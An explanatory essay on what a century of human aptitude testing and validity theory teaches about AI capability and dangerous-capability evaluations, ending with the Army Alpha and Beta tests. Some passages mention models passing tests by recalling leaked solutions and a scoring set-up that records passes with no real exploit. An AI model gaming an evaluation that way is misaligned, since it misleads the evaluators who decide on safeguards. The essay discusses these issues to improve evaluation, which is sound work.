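# What a century of aptitude testing shows about evaluating AI capabilities

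## Aptitude tests for people and capability tests for AI

An aptitude test is a set of standard tasks, usually short, that an examiner uses to estimate how well a person will learn or do something later. Schools, armies and employers have used such tests since the early 1900s to place pupils, sort recruits and choose staff. Developers of artificial intelligence, or outside evaluators, now test models in a similar way. They give a model a set of problems, count how many it solves, and use the result to describe what the model can do and sometimes to decide whether to release it. Both practices draw broad conclusions from a small sample of behaviour collected under artificial conditions. Personnel psychologists have spent over a century finding out when such conclusions are justified, and they have made some well-documented mistakes.

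### Aptitude, knowledge and work samples

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Testing and Assessment* (1999), a guide for employers, defines a test as any instrument or procedure that samples behaviour or performance, which includes job interviews as well as written tests. An ability test, as most aptitude tests are now called, consists of problems in areas such as verbal reasoning, arithmetic or mechanics, and these problems need not resemble the job. A knowledge test, such as the licensing exam for accountants, has questions about the job itself. In a work sample, the candidate does part of the actual job. For example, an applicant for a job repairing office machines has to find the fault in a broken one.

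Work samples are clearly relevant to the job, and candidates tend to think them fairer than other tests, but they can be expensive to develop and run. One ability test can be used for many different jobs, but the employer has to make a longer inference, for example from how well someone solves number puzzles to how well they will work with photocopiers.

The line between aptitude and knowledge is less sharp than the names suggest. Early on, psychologists widely assumed that aptitude tests measured an inborn capacity and that achievement tests (tests of what a person has learned) measured the effects of teaching. Anastasi (1984), in *Aptitude and Achievement Tests*, wanted testers to stop using both words. She argued that both kinds of test measure developed abilities, meaning what a person can do at the time, and that neither shows why the person can do it. Truman Kelley had already calculated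 in 1927 that the intelligence and achievement tests then in wide use overlapped by about 90%.

In Anastasi's account, aptitude and achievement tests still differ in two ways, both matters of degree. First, testers can specify more exactly the experience that an achievement test draws on. An exam in solid geometry presupposes a course in solid geometry, while the Stanford-Binet intelligence test presupposes little beyond growing up in twentieth-century America. Second, people mostly use achievement tests to establish where someone stands now, and aptitude tests to predict how someone will do after further training. "Aptitude" therefore describes a use of a score more than a trait of the person. In 1982, the board that runs the Graduate Record Examinations, an American admissions test, accepted this point and renamed its Aptitude Test the General Test.

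### From Binet to competency frameworks

The first attempts to measure intelligence tested the senses. In 1888 Francis Galton set up a laboratory where he measured eyesight, hearing and breathing capacity, on the theory that people with sharper senses are more intelligent. By 1901 the American psychologist James McKeen Cattell and his students had compared such measurements with students' grades and found no relationship (Minton, 1998). Most researchers then abandoned the approach.

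That work came from Alfred Binet, a French psychologist with a narrower and more practical job. In 1904 the minister of public instruction appointed him to a commission on Paris schoolchildren who could not keep up with their lessons. The commission wanted special classes for these children and needed a way to identify them. Binet and a young physician, Théodore Simon, tried out tasks on children from schools, hospitals, orphanages and asylums, and kept thirty that separated the slow learners from the rest. The tasks ranged in difficulty from following a lighted match with the eyes to explaining the difference between abstract words such as boredom and weariness. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) criticised colleagues who devised tests from theory and never tried them in a school.

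Binet also set tight limits on what a result meant. The scale described a child's condition on the day of the examination. It did not show whether the child's difficulty was inborn or acquired, and he declined to predict whether it would last. He even denied that the scale measured intelligence in the strict sense, because intellectual qualities cannot be laid end to end like lengths. The scale ranked children, which was enough for practical purposes.

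The same paper does use the term "natural intelligence", by which Binet meant intelligence apart from schooling, and he believed that his tasks measured it without the influence of schooling. Few testers today would agree. But he did not think intelligence was fixed. In 1909 he protested against the "brutal pessimism" of philosophers who held that nobody could increase a person's intelligence, and he pointed out that children from rich families would score a year or two ahead of the Paris pupils whose results set his norms.

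Employers turned to testing to solve problems of their own. Münsterberg's *Psychology and Industrial Efficiency* (1913) examined how to select drivers for electric street railways, at a time when accident claims cost some companies as much as 13% of their gross earnings. This kind of work, which imitated a job in the laboratory or tested its component skills, became known as psychotechnics. During the First World War, some 1,750,000 American soldiers took the Army Alpha or Beta, which were group intelligence tests. Army psychologists also developed trade tests to find out which recruits really were cooks or mechanics. Ackerman notes in *Abilities and skills* that the most successful of these had recruits demonstrate their trade.

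By 1923 Americans could choose among forty different intelligence tests. But according to the National Research Council's *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion*, the employment tests of the 1920s failed fairly consistently to predict which employees would perform better. Testing expanded further in the Second World War. *Behavioral Science in the Army* (Zeidner and Drucker, 1988) reports that more than 9 million soldiers took the Army General Classification Test. The air services used batteries of tests to sort pilots from navigators and bombardiers. In the 1970s psychologists compiled large taxonomies of human performance, and over the following decades many employers adopted competency frameworks, which list the characteristics an employer thinks good performance requires. The American armed forces meanwhile went back to work samples and in the 1980s built hands-on tests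 for a selection of military jobs.

### How evaluators test AI models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so anyone can compare models on the same material. Humanity's Last Exam, released in 2025, has about 2,500 questions that specialists wrote in a wide range of academic subjects. Each question has a definite answer that a program can check, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. The most similar kind of test for people is the knowledge test.

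An agent task gives the model a goal and some tools, and the score depends on what the model gets done. In Terminal-Bench, the model receives a command line on an isolated computer and an instruction, such as to compile a program or set up a server. A script then checks the state of the machine. This comes close to a work sample. The terms "agent task" and "benchmark" overlap, since Terminal-Bench is a benchmark made up of agent tasks.

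Dangerous-capability evaluations test for abilities that could cause severe harm. In the Virology Capabilities Test, also from 2025, models must find the mistakes in laboratory work with viruses. The test is an ordinary question paper, but it differs from other tests in the decision that may depend on the score, such as whether a developer adds safeguards before release.

A capability taxonomy is an ordered list of the abilities that AI systems may have. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published one that rates AI on nine scales, including language, problem solving and manipulation of objects. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, an earlier paper from the same project, Hernández-Orallo listed fourteen abilities drawn from human psychology, animal research and AI. He counted two abilities as separate if a system could conceivably master one and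 fail at the other.

Hernández-Orallo wanted evaluators to measure abilities because success at one task had been a poor predictor of success at the next. Computers beat the best humans at chess in the late 1990s but took about twenty more years to do so at Go, using completely different methods. Ackerman, a psychologist writing in the same OECD volume, drew on the testing of people to recommend that AI instead be tested on the knowledge and skills that licensing exams cover. Scores on ability tests help predict who will do well in training, but they do not show whether someone can do physics or plumbing. The chess example is dated, since a single general-purpose model now takes on work in many fields, but the disagreement is still relevant because it concerns how much a score shows about performance on tasks outside the test.

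Anastasi's point about prior experience also applies to models. A model's experience is mainly its training data, and outsiders seldom know in detail what that data contains. They may therefore be unable to tell whether a model worked out a correct answer or reproduced it from its training data.

### Six applicants and their scores

A small hiring case that Henry Link described in *Employment psychology* (1919) helps explain the technical terms. A factory was recruiting for work that nobody there did yet, so the testers could not try their tests on existing staff first. They tested young women who came in looking for work, used the results to choose among them, and after one to two months tried to compare the results with job performance.

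In this invented example, six people apply for a job packing boxes, and the factory hires them all. Each takes a twenty-item test of fitting shapes into gaps, then takes it again a week later. After two months, the factory counts how many boxes each person packs in an hour.

| Applicant | Test score | Score a week later | Boxes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 15 | 41 |
| B | 15 | 17 | 45 |
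| C | 13 | 11 | 35 |
| D | 11 | 13 | 39 |
| E | 9 | 7 | 43 |
| F | 7 | 9 | 37 |

The *construct* is the attribute that the test's maker wants to measure but nobody can observe directly. Here it is something like spatial ability. The U.S. Department of Labor gives physical strength as an example. We never see strength itself, only people who lift heavy objects or try and fail.

The *criterion* is the outcome outside the test that the score should predict, in this case boxes per hour. Somebody has to choose it, and the factory could have counted breakages or asked supervisors for ratings instead. The same test might then have looked better or worse. During the Second World War, the American air services checked their pilot tests against completion of flight training, which is not the same as skill in combat.

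A *correlation* is a number between −1 and +1 that shows how closely two sets of figures rise and fall together. The usual formula is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x is a person's test score, y is the same person's output, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, here 12 and 40. Applicant A scored 5 above the average and packed 1 above it, which contributes 5 × 1 = 5. Applicant E scored 3 below and packed 3 above, which contributes −9. The six products add up to 22. The bottom line of the formula, the total that a perfect match would have given, comes to 70. So r is 22/70, or about .31.

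A *validity coefficient* is the correlation between test scores and a criterion. A coefficient of .31 is ordinary, though it may look low. The U.S. Department of Labor puts the typical range for a single test at .21 to .35 and rates such tests "likely to be useful". It explains that coefficients rarely exceed .40 because success at work depends on many other things.

If the factory had only three places and gave them to A, B and C, those three would average 40.3 boxes an hour, against 39.7 for the three it turned away. It would have hired the slowest packer of the six and rejected the second fastest. A test with a coefficient of .31 can still pay for itself over hundreds of hires, but it reveals little about any one applicant. Six people are also far too few to establish the coefficient. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −.67 to +.90, so these figures could come from a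 very good test or from one that picks the wrong people.

*Reliability* is how consistent scores are when someone repeats the measurement. The correlation between the two sittings is 58/70, or .83, which the U.S. Department of Labor would call good. But every applicant's score changed by two points, and C and D changed places. With three jobs to fill, a factory that tested a week later would have hired D instead of C. A highly reliable test isn't necessarily useful, either. Shoe size hardly varies from one week to the next, but it presumably has nothing to do with packing.

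The table would work as well with six AI models in place of the applicants. The first column would hold their benchmark scores and the second their scores from another run, perhaps with the questions reworded. The last column is harder to fill. For an office assistant, it might hold the share of real assignments the model completes without a person having to redo them. For a dangerous capability, the criterion is a catastrophe that evaluators hope will never happen.

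Applicant A's score of 17 out of 20 on a particular day is not in dispute. Saying that A would do well on similar puzzles, has good spatial ability, or will pack quickly goes beyond the score. Saying that F, who scored 7, cannot do the job goes further still, and F in fact packed more boxes than C. People make the same inferences when a model scores 17 out of 20, often with more at stake than a packing job. What can we conclude from a person's or a model's score, and what evidence does each conclusion need besides the score?

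## What a test score can be used to claim

In the first half of the twentieth century, most testers would have called a test valid for any outcome that rose and fell with its scores. The psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote in 1946 that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates". Most measurement specialists now define *validity* as how far evidence and theory support a given interpretation or use of a test score. They adopted this more demanding definition because a correlation turned out to be weak evidence for much of what testers wanted to say about people.

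### Valid for whatever it predicts

*Evaluating Test Validity* (Shepard, 1993) describes how correlations became the standard. Before the First World War, psychologists mostly compared tests with one another and thought it unscientific to check them against practical outcomes. The apparent success of the Army Alpha changed their minds, and from about 1920 to 1950 the correlation between a test and a criterion was the usual proof that the test worked. This makes sense for a factory hiring packers, because the employer needs people who can pack boxes and doesn't need to know whether fitting shapes into gaps is really "spatial ability".

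A test can predict an outcome for a reason that won't last. In an example that Shepard takes from the psychologist Robert Guion, arm length predicts how fast people pack on an assembly line, but only because of the arbitrary distance between their seats and the materials. If someone moves the chairs, the prediction fails. The measure of the outcome may also be faulty, as when supervisors' ratings share a bias with the test. And a sensible test may show no correlation at all. Among people who have passed a written driving test, higher scorers need not be safer drivers, because they all know the minimum.

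Attributes such as anxiety and intelligence posed a bigger problem because no single outcome could serve as the criterion. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagined a psychologist who wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a test figure have the trait of compulsive rigidity. The obvious criterion is a psychiatrist's rating. But suppose the psychiatrist rated an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so it is arbitrary to treat the rating as the truth and judge the test against it.

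People can even come to trust a test more than the criterion it was first judged against. Psychologists first valued Binet's scale because it tended to agree with teachers' judgements. By the 1950s, Cronbach and Meehl noted, if a child had an IQ of 135 but three teachers complained that the child was stupid, a psychologist would ask what was holding the child back or misleading the teachers, rather than conclude that the test had failed. Similarly, people first trusted thermometers because they roughly agreed with the sense of touch, and now trust them more than touch.

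In 1954 the American Psychological Association published its first technical recommendations for tests, which distinguished four types of validity. Content validity meant that the questions were a fair sample of a defined set of tasks. Predictive validity meant that scores correlated with a later outcome, and concurrent validity with one measured at about the same time. Construct validity, the new type, applied to tests of attributes that nobody could observe directly or tie to one criterion.

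### A network of expected relations

Cronbach and Meehl, who had both worked on those recommendations, explained construct validity with an imaginary test X. Scores on X correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for a tester who only wants to predict palm sweating. But if the tester says that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat.

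To settle this, the tester works out what else should be true under each explanation. If X measures anxiety, high scorers should seem tense to people who know them and think less clearly during painful electric shocks. In the example, X correlates .45 with apparent tension, .55 with impaired thinking under shock, and .68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire. If X measured ambition, scores should be related to social class and career aims, but they are not. The tester can then be fairly confident that X measures anxiety, provided the current theory of anxiety fits all these results.

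Cronbach and Meehl called such a set of expected relations a *nomological network*. It links constructs to one another and, at some points, to observable things. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, much as a physicist explains what an electron is by stating the laws it obeys. Varied predictions, when confirmed, are stronger evidence than similar ones, because a rival explanation is less likely to account for all of them.

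A prediction can fail because the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory of the construct is wrong, or the study was poor, and the failure alone doesn't show which. A tester may revise the theory, but must then collect new data to check the revision. Cronbach and Meehl thought that someone who privately blames the theory every time and never builds a better one is headed for delusion. They also thought that until the evidence is available, a test's users should treat its scores as suggestions and not base final decisions on them.

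They also doubted that a single number could usually express construct validity, though the data may set limits on it. Suppose that a test of creativity correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and that creativity is defined as independent of knowledge. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16% (.40²) of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with performance on a laboratory problem that takes some creativity to solve, that suggests a lower limit of 36% (.60²) for the share that does reflect creativity. Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variation. The 36% is tentative, because the test and the laboratory problem may overlap in some irrelevant respect.

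The best-known sentence in the paper is "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." For example, Edward Strong found that most college students with high engineering scores on his vocational interest questionnaire were in engineering careers nineteen years later. This supports using the engineering score to predict careers, but it gives much weaker support to using the art or management score in the same way, since those interests may settle later in life.

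All of this depends on having a network that people agree on. If one psychologist counts only open assault as "aggressiveness" and another includes repressed hostility, the same results may convince the first that a test does not measure aggressiveness and the second that it does. Cronbach and Meehl admitted that psychology's theories were crude and only half explicit. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers have followed their advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

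### One concept of validity, and two threats to it

By the 1980s many specialists thought it was a mistake to divide validity into separate types. Testers had treated the types as alternatives, checking only the content of a school exam or only the correlations of a hiring test. In his 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick argued that all these kinds of evidence bear on a single question, which is what the scores mean and whether that meaning justifies how people use them.

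Messick named two main threats to validity and thought both were present in every assessment. *Construct underrepresentation* occurs when a test leaves out part of what it is meant to measure, as when a driving test includes no night driving. *Construct-irrelevant variance* occurs when scores differ for reasons other than the attribute being tested. An irrelevant feature can make a test too hard, as when difficult English in a history exam lowers the marks of people who know the history but read English poorly. It can also make a test too easy, as when a candidate already knows a passage in a reading test well.

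Both kinds of irrelevant variance have close equivalents in AI. A model may give the right answer but lose the mark because the scoring program rejects its format. It may also gain a mark because the question and its solution were in its training data. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed case, a test of how well people work with an AI assistant. If a candidate pastes the question into the assistant and hands in the reply, the score measures the AI rather than the candidate.

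Whether a source of variation is irrelevant depends on the claim. Messick pointed out that a heavy reading load distorts a test of subject knowledge, but an employer who only wants to predict performance may welcome it if the job involves a lot of reading. Likewise, a scoring program that rejects badly formatted answers distorts a test of a model's knowledge, but it may be fair in a test of whether the model can feed data into other software.

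His most disputed step was to count the consequences of testing as part of validity. Shepard illustrates why this matters with American schools that used tests of "readiness" to decide which children should wait a year before starting regular kindergarten. Even if the tests accurately predict who will do worse at school, delaying low scorers is justified only if they do better with the extra year than they would have done without it. The studies that Shepard reviewed found no academic benefit and some emotional harm.

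### From a score to a decision, step by step

Messick's theory leaves testers with a lot to do and little guidance on where to begin. Michael Kane, an American measurement theorist, proposed that testers write out the argument from the score to the decision and then check each step. Peh and colleagues summarise this argument as four inferences, which the packing test can illustrate. *Scoring* turns what applicant A did into a mark of 17 out of 20, and requires a correct answer key. *Generalisation* extends the result from those twenty puzzles to all puzzles of that kind, and requires the twenty to be a fair sample. *Extrapolation* goes from puzzles to packing, and requires evidence that people who do well at one do well at the other. The last inference, the *decision* to hire A, also depends on wages, the other applicants and what a bad hire costs.

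Kane compared the steps to the spans of a bridge. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) draws the practical lesson that testers should look for the weakest step, because extra evidence for a strong one doesn't support the others. Very precise scores, for example, don't show that puzzles resemble packing. If a step fails, the tester can often narrow the claim instead of abandoning the test.

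### Whether the attribute has to exist

Kane and Messick both treat validity as a property of interpretations. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) returns to treating it as a property of the test itself. The paper argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, nothing else is required, and correlations cannot make up for the absence of either condition.

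For Borsboom and colleagues, a thermometer measures temperature because heat makes the mercury expand, even if its readings also correlate strongly with ice-cream sales. Constructs such as spatial ability are more doubtful. Scores on several puzzles could rise and fall together because one ability affects them all, or because the same schools teach several separate skills, and both explanations can fit the same correlations. Borsboom and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to spend less time on how an attribute relates to other attributes and more on how it affects the scores.

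The difficulty is that nobody knows how to show that intelligence exists in the way that temperature does. An employer may also have good reason to use a test that predicts well for unknown reasons. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the two views as complementary, with Borsboom's stating what must be true if a test measures something and Kane's stating how to argue for a conclusion from its scores. That seems right, and it suggests that the objection is strongest against claims about causes. Someone can say that high scorers tend to pack faster without claiming that any attribute exists, but needs evidence of a cause to say that they pack faster *because* of their spatial ability.

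### One security test and six claims

Suppose a developer tests a model on software security. The model gets 50 programs on isolated computers, each program with a known flaw. It passes a task if it exploits the flaw and retrieves a protected file. It passes 45 of the 50. People might then make any of six claims.

| Claim | What it would mean here |
|---|---|
| Performance claim | The model passed 45 of these 50 tasks under these conditions |
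| Domain claim | It would pass about 90% of other tasks of the same kind |
| Capability claim | It has an ability to find and exploit software flaws, and this ability explains the score |
| Prediction claim | It could break into the systems of real companies |
| Inability claim | It cannot exploit the type of flaw in the five tasks it failed |
| Decision claim | The developer should add safeguards before releasing it |

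A *performance claim* is that a system got a certain score on a certain test under certain conditions. It needs the least evidence, but the developer still has to record which version of the model took the test, what tools it had and how many attempts it could make, since passing on the first try differs from passing once in ten. Somebody should also read the records of the successful runs. If a set-up mistake had left the protected file readable all along, the scoring program would record a pass even though the model had exploited nothing.

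A *domain claim* is an inference that the system would do about as well on other tasks of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient for this inference: the model had no prior access to the test tasks, the tasks are a random sample from the domain, and there are enough of them. If the first two hold, the usual 95% confidence interval for a score of 45 out of 50 is about 79% to 96%. Those two conditions often do not hold. For example, security researchers publish write-ups of the flaws they find, and a model may have been trained on them. Testing the model on flaws found after the developer finished collecting training data would be a better check than adding more tasks from the old set.

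A *capability claim* adds that the system has an ability that explains its scores. It therefore needs evidence against other explanations. For instance, the model might recognise the layout of a well-known training exercise and recall the standard solution. Evaluators could rewrite the programs so that each flaw is in an unfamiliar place, or test the same skill in a different format, such as repairing flaws instead of exploiting them. They should also check that the scores do not just reflect another attribute, such as general programming skill. Psychologists have a formal method for this, called multitrait-multimethod analysis. Underrepresentation is also a risk. If each task supplies one short program with one flaw, the test leaves out deciding where to look in a large system.

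Capability claims are hard to support, but Cronbach and Meehl argued that they are useful because people who use tests often need forecasts about situations that nobody has studied. A counsellor who knows only that test X predicts sweaty palms can't say how a client will cope with a new job. Knowing that the client is prone to anxiety would help. Developers are in the same position when they release a model to people who will use it in ways that no one has tried.

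A *prediction claim* concerns how the system will perform or behave in real use. Real companies have staff who notice intrusions, and their networks weren't designed to contain a solvable puzzle. The most direct evidence would come from attempts on real systems with the owners' permission, or from comparing earlier models' scores with what people later managed to do with those models. Such evidence can support a prediction even if nobody can explain the scores, but an unexplained prediction may fail when circumstances change, as with arm length and packing. Evaluators also have to say whether they are predicting what the model could do or what it will do. A model that can break into a company may refuse to, and a test that rewards break-ins isn't designed to measure how often it would refuse.

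An *inability claim* is a claim that the system cannot do a given thing. Suppose all five failures involved the same type of flaw. A model with a true success rate of 45% on such flaws would still fail five independent tasks in a row about one time in twenty (.55⁵ ≈ .05), so five failures cannot rule out a success rate of almost one half. More attempts would narrow the range, but even a low rate is enough for an attacker who can try a thousand times. At 1% per independent attempt, that attacker is almost certain to succeed at least once. Repeating identical attempts also cannot show what the model could do with better instructions, better tools or some extra training. An inability claim therefore requires evidence that the testers made a serious effort to get the model's best performance, and it holds only for the kinds of help they tried.

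A *decision claim* is that the score justifies a particular action. Like the schools with their readiness tests, the developer needs to know what would happen under each option, including whether safeguards would stop attackers and whether they would also hamper the people who repair software. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Kane, ask whether a decision rule reflects the benefits and drawbacks of acting, treats different groups fairly and avoids bad effects on the wider system. People who accept the same capability claim can disagree about all of this and about the *threshold*, the score at which the decision should change.

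The six claims do not build on one another in order. The developer could decide to add safeguards based on the performance claim alone, if safeguards are easy to add and a mistake would be very harmful. The 45 tasks that the model passed give no support to an inability claim.

### What this means for AI benchmarks

Several researchers have used validity theory to examine what existing benchmarks can show. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) first distinguishes claims about something directly measurable, such as accuracy on textbook algebra, from claims about a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. The further a claim goes beyond what the evaluators measured, the more evidence it needs.

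Salaudeen and colleagues applied this to GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The narrowest claim is that a model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those subjects. Experts wrote the questions and did much better on them than non-experts, which is decent evidence that the questions require specialist knowledge. A broader claim is that the model can answer scientific questions in general. To support it, one would want to know whether GPQA scores match scores on other exams, such as those in real graduate programmes, and whether they predict later performance. The GPQA paper reports neither. The broadest claim is that the model has a general ability to reason. For that, researchers would need to show that GPQA scores agree with other measures of reasoning and do not merely reflect memorised facts. Salaudeen and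 colleagues add that AI has no explicit nomological network, meaning a theory of how "reasoning" in a model should relate to other traits and measures. But they object to discarding a benchmark that fails to support the broadest claim, since it may still support a narrower one.

Researchers had years of ImageNet results with which to check the inferences. In its best-known form, ImageNet requires a program to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and the best error rates fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Those gains could have reflected better image recognition in general or only better performance on ImageNet. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set by the same method as the original, and models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their order stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka found the same pattern in other studies, where scores dropped sharply on new sets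 of images but the ranking of models was largely stable.

The scoring rule also had problems. A model got a photograph right if the official label was among its five guesses. In an example from Freiesleben and Zezulka, a model that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan for a picture of a miniature schnauzer gets full marks. They conclude that ImageNet is good evidence about which models are better but poor evidence about how often a model will be right elsewhere. That is enough for researchers who want to know whether a new method is an improvement, but it would not be enough for a safety decision that depends on whether a model can do something dangerous at all.

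Failure is no easier to interpret than success. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams submitted models to predict how the lives of American teenagers had turned out, using surveys of 4,242 families over fifteen years. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for school grades was 0.19. The data may have limited the scores. The surveys contained 12,942 variables, a great many for that number of families. When researchers later interviewed forty of the children and their families, they also found relevant facts that the surveys had missed, such as one girl's strong support from people outside her immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept only the narrower claim that predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor, not the claim that nobody can predict such outcomes. Someone who concludes from failed attempts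 that a model can't do a task has to rule out the same sort of alternative explanation.

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that even a plain percentage of correct answers assumes a theory of what capability is, because it treats every question as equally informative. Under *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that many modern exams use, questions differ in difficulty and in how sharply they separate strong from weak candidates. Two models that each pass 45 security tasks could then get different ability estimates because they failed different tasks. Other theories replace the single ability with a list of skills. To answer 3 + 4 − 1, for example, a person needs both addition and subtraction, though someone with both skills may make a mistake and someone with neither may guess correctly.

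Jo and Wilson don't say which theory is correct. They want evaluators to state which one they are using. Most of these theories also share an assumption that they think current AI systems violate, which is that errors are random and average out. They rewrite the standard equation, in which a score is true ability plus random error, roughly as follows:

score on a question = ability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

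The settings include how much randomness the developer allows in the model's answers, and the context includes any standing instructions the model receives. An instruction that makes the model more cautious may lower its score on every security task, and adding more tasks won't cancel the effect. Wording causes a similar problem because a benchmark normally contains only one version of each question, so nobody can tell from the score how the model would have done with different wording.

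### Human tests and artificial test-takers

Some critics would say that this borrowing is a mistake, because tests made for people rely on assumptions about human minds. Cronbach and Meehl did define a construct as a postulated attribute of *people*. And what a question measures depends on how the test-taker works out the answer. Psychologists test short-term memory by reading out a string of digits and asking a person to repeat it, and most people manage about seven. A language model has the whole string in its input, so it can copy out a much longer one, but this shows nothing about a memory like ours. A century of research on what digit span correlates with in people, such as school grades, therefore gives no reason to expect the same correlations in models.

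Validity can also apply to AI systems, because it concerns inferences from scores, and those inferences need not be about people. Messick wrote that scores may describe groups, objects and institutions as well as people, and gave the quality of artistic products and school dropout rates as examples. None of Kane's four steps requires the test-taker to have a mind. In every case, someone samples behaviour, draws a conclusion that goes beyond the sample, and has to justify it.

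These positions conflict less than they seem to, and Freiesleben and Zezulka hold both. They think researchers should not simply give language models tests designed for humans, but also that the methods for validating human tests are useful for AI. An evaluator who gives a model an intelligence test can apply those methods but can't rely on the test's existing validation studies, which show only what the scores mean for people.

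The time a person takes to answer a question is a clue to their effort and fluency. This relation doesn't carry over to AI models. Jo and Wilson point out that a model's delay often depends on hardware and on how many other users it is serving, which have nothing to do with ability. Some newer models, though, adjust how much they reason before they answer. The length of that reasoning may again be informative, but evaluators would have to study models to establish what it indicates.

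People still disagree about capability claims. By Borsboom's standard, saying that a test measures reasoning in models means saying that models have such an attribute and that it causes their scores. But what we call reasoning could be one ability in people and several unrelated ones in a model, or models could have abilities we have no word for. We can't settle this by adopting a definition. Performance and domain claims don't depend on the answer, and neither do many useful prediction claims.

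Evaluators of models have some advantages over testers of people, including exact repetition. A person who retakes a test remembers the first sitting and has had other experiences since. A fixed copy of a model, given no record of the first sitting, starts the second in exactly the same state. Evaluators can therefore ask one question hundreds of times, in dozens of wordings, and measure several of the effects in Jo and Wilson's equation that testers of people usually have to assume away. In about 700 simulated runs with no skilled person involved, Peh and colleagues found that the AI behind their test could get past many of the familiar ways of making a task hard.

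Having many copies also allows unusually clean experiments. To find out whether a hint affects people's scores, a tester must compare two groups that may differ in other ways. An evaluator can give the hint to one copy of a model and withhold it from another. Evaluators can also use copies to check for coaching. Cronbach and Meehl, following the psychologist Harold Gulliksen, wrote that a test has validity as a measure of intellectual functioning if coaching that raises its scores also improves schoolwork, and poor validity if the coaching raises only the scores. An evaluator can train one copy on practice problems, leave another alone, and see whether the first also gets better at anything else. But 700 runs of one model still come from a single test-taker, so they give little information about other models. Peh and colleagues advise testers to repeat such measurements whenever the model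 changes.

The third advantage is access to the test-taker's internals. Messick thought that studying the processes behind people's answers might provide the most illuminating evidence, but the simplest method he could offer was to ask people to think aloud. Researchers who have a model's files can record its internal activity during a task, change part of that activity, and see whether the answer changes. This is close to the evidence Borsboom and colleagues asked for, because it bears directly on what causes the score. In the security example, it might help to show whether the model had analysed a program or recalled a published solution. However, reading a pattern of activity as "recall" is another inference that researchers must validate. Outside evaluators often can't use this method, because many developers let them send questions to a model but don't give them its files.

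## The Army Alpha and Beta tests of 1917 to 1919

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, its army had to assign a huge number of recruits about whom it knew almost nothing. Psychologists offered to help, and by the end of January 1919 they had tested 1,726,966 men. They worked fast but kept detailed records, so we can trace the scores from the training camps to their later use in arguments about race and immigration.

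### Building the tests

Robert Yerkes, who led the work, was a specialist in animal behaviour at Harvard and president of the American Psychological Association in 1917. From May to July that year, he and six colleagues met at a training school in Vineland, New Jersey, to draft the first tests. One of them was Lewis Terman, who had adapted Binet's scale for American use as the Stanford-Binet. Yerkes (1919), in *Report of the Psychology Committee of the National Research Council*, recalled that the psychologists had offered to examine recruits for nervous instability and poor self-control as well as mental deficiency. They soon limited themselves to intelligence.

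The Army accepted the tests for trial in August. *Measuring the Mental Strength of an Army* (Yerkes, 1918) reports that nearly 100,000 men in four camps took them between October and December. The psychologists revised them early in 1918, and at the end of April the camps began using the new versions, Alpha for men who could read English and Beta for men who could not.

Meanwhile the purpose of the tests had changed. Yerkes had expected mainly to find recruits who were mentally unfit to serve. During the trial, officers began to ask for other things, and by 1919 he could list seven uses, including choosing candidates for officer training, grouping men who could learn at the same pace, and giving each company of a regiment about the same mental strength. *The Origins and Consequences of Mental Testing in the U.S. Military* (Robinson, 2025) describes this as the first testing programme to move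 explicitly from specialised tests to tests of general underlying ability, which made them suitable for situations nobody had considered at the start. But each new use needed its own evidence, because a test that picks out men who can't follow simple orders does not necessarily pick out good officers.

### What the recruits had to do

Alpha had eight parts. *A Study of American Intelligence* (Brigham, 1923) reprints them with their time limits. In the first part, an examiner read out commands. For one, the men had five seconds to draw a line from the first circle to the fourth that passed below the second and above the third. The second part had twenty arithmetic problems to solve in five minutes, starting with the sum of 60 guns and 5 guns. The other six parts tested common sense, synonyms and antonyms, scrambled sentences, number series, analogies and general knowledge.

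Beta had seven parts and required no reading. The men traced routes through mazes, counted cubes in drawings, continued patterns of X's and O's, replaced digits with symbols, compared long numbers, drew the missing parts of pictures and showed how shapes fit together into a square. Examiners explained the tasks mostly in mime. For the picture test, the examiner pointed to a drawing of a hand missing a finger and said "Fix it", and an assistant at the blackboard looked puzzled, then drew the finger.

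Camps had no uniform way of deciding who took which test. *Stephen Jay Gould's Analysis of the Army Beta Test* (Warne, Burton and colleagues, 2019) reports that examiners typically asked whether a man could read a newspaper and write a letter home, though some camps also required a certain number of years at school. Men who did badly on Alpha were supposed to take Beta, and men who did badly on Beta were supposed to be examined individually. The psychologists planned these retests because they could not tell from a score of zero whether a man had low ability or had not understood the instructions. In the rush, however, they failed to recall everyone who should have been retested.

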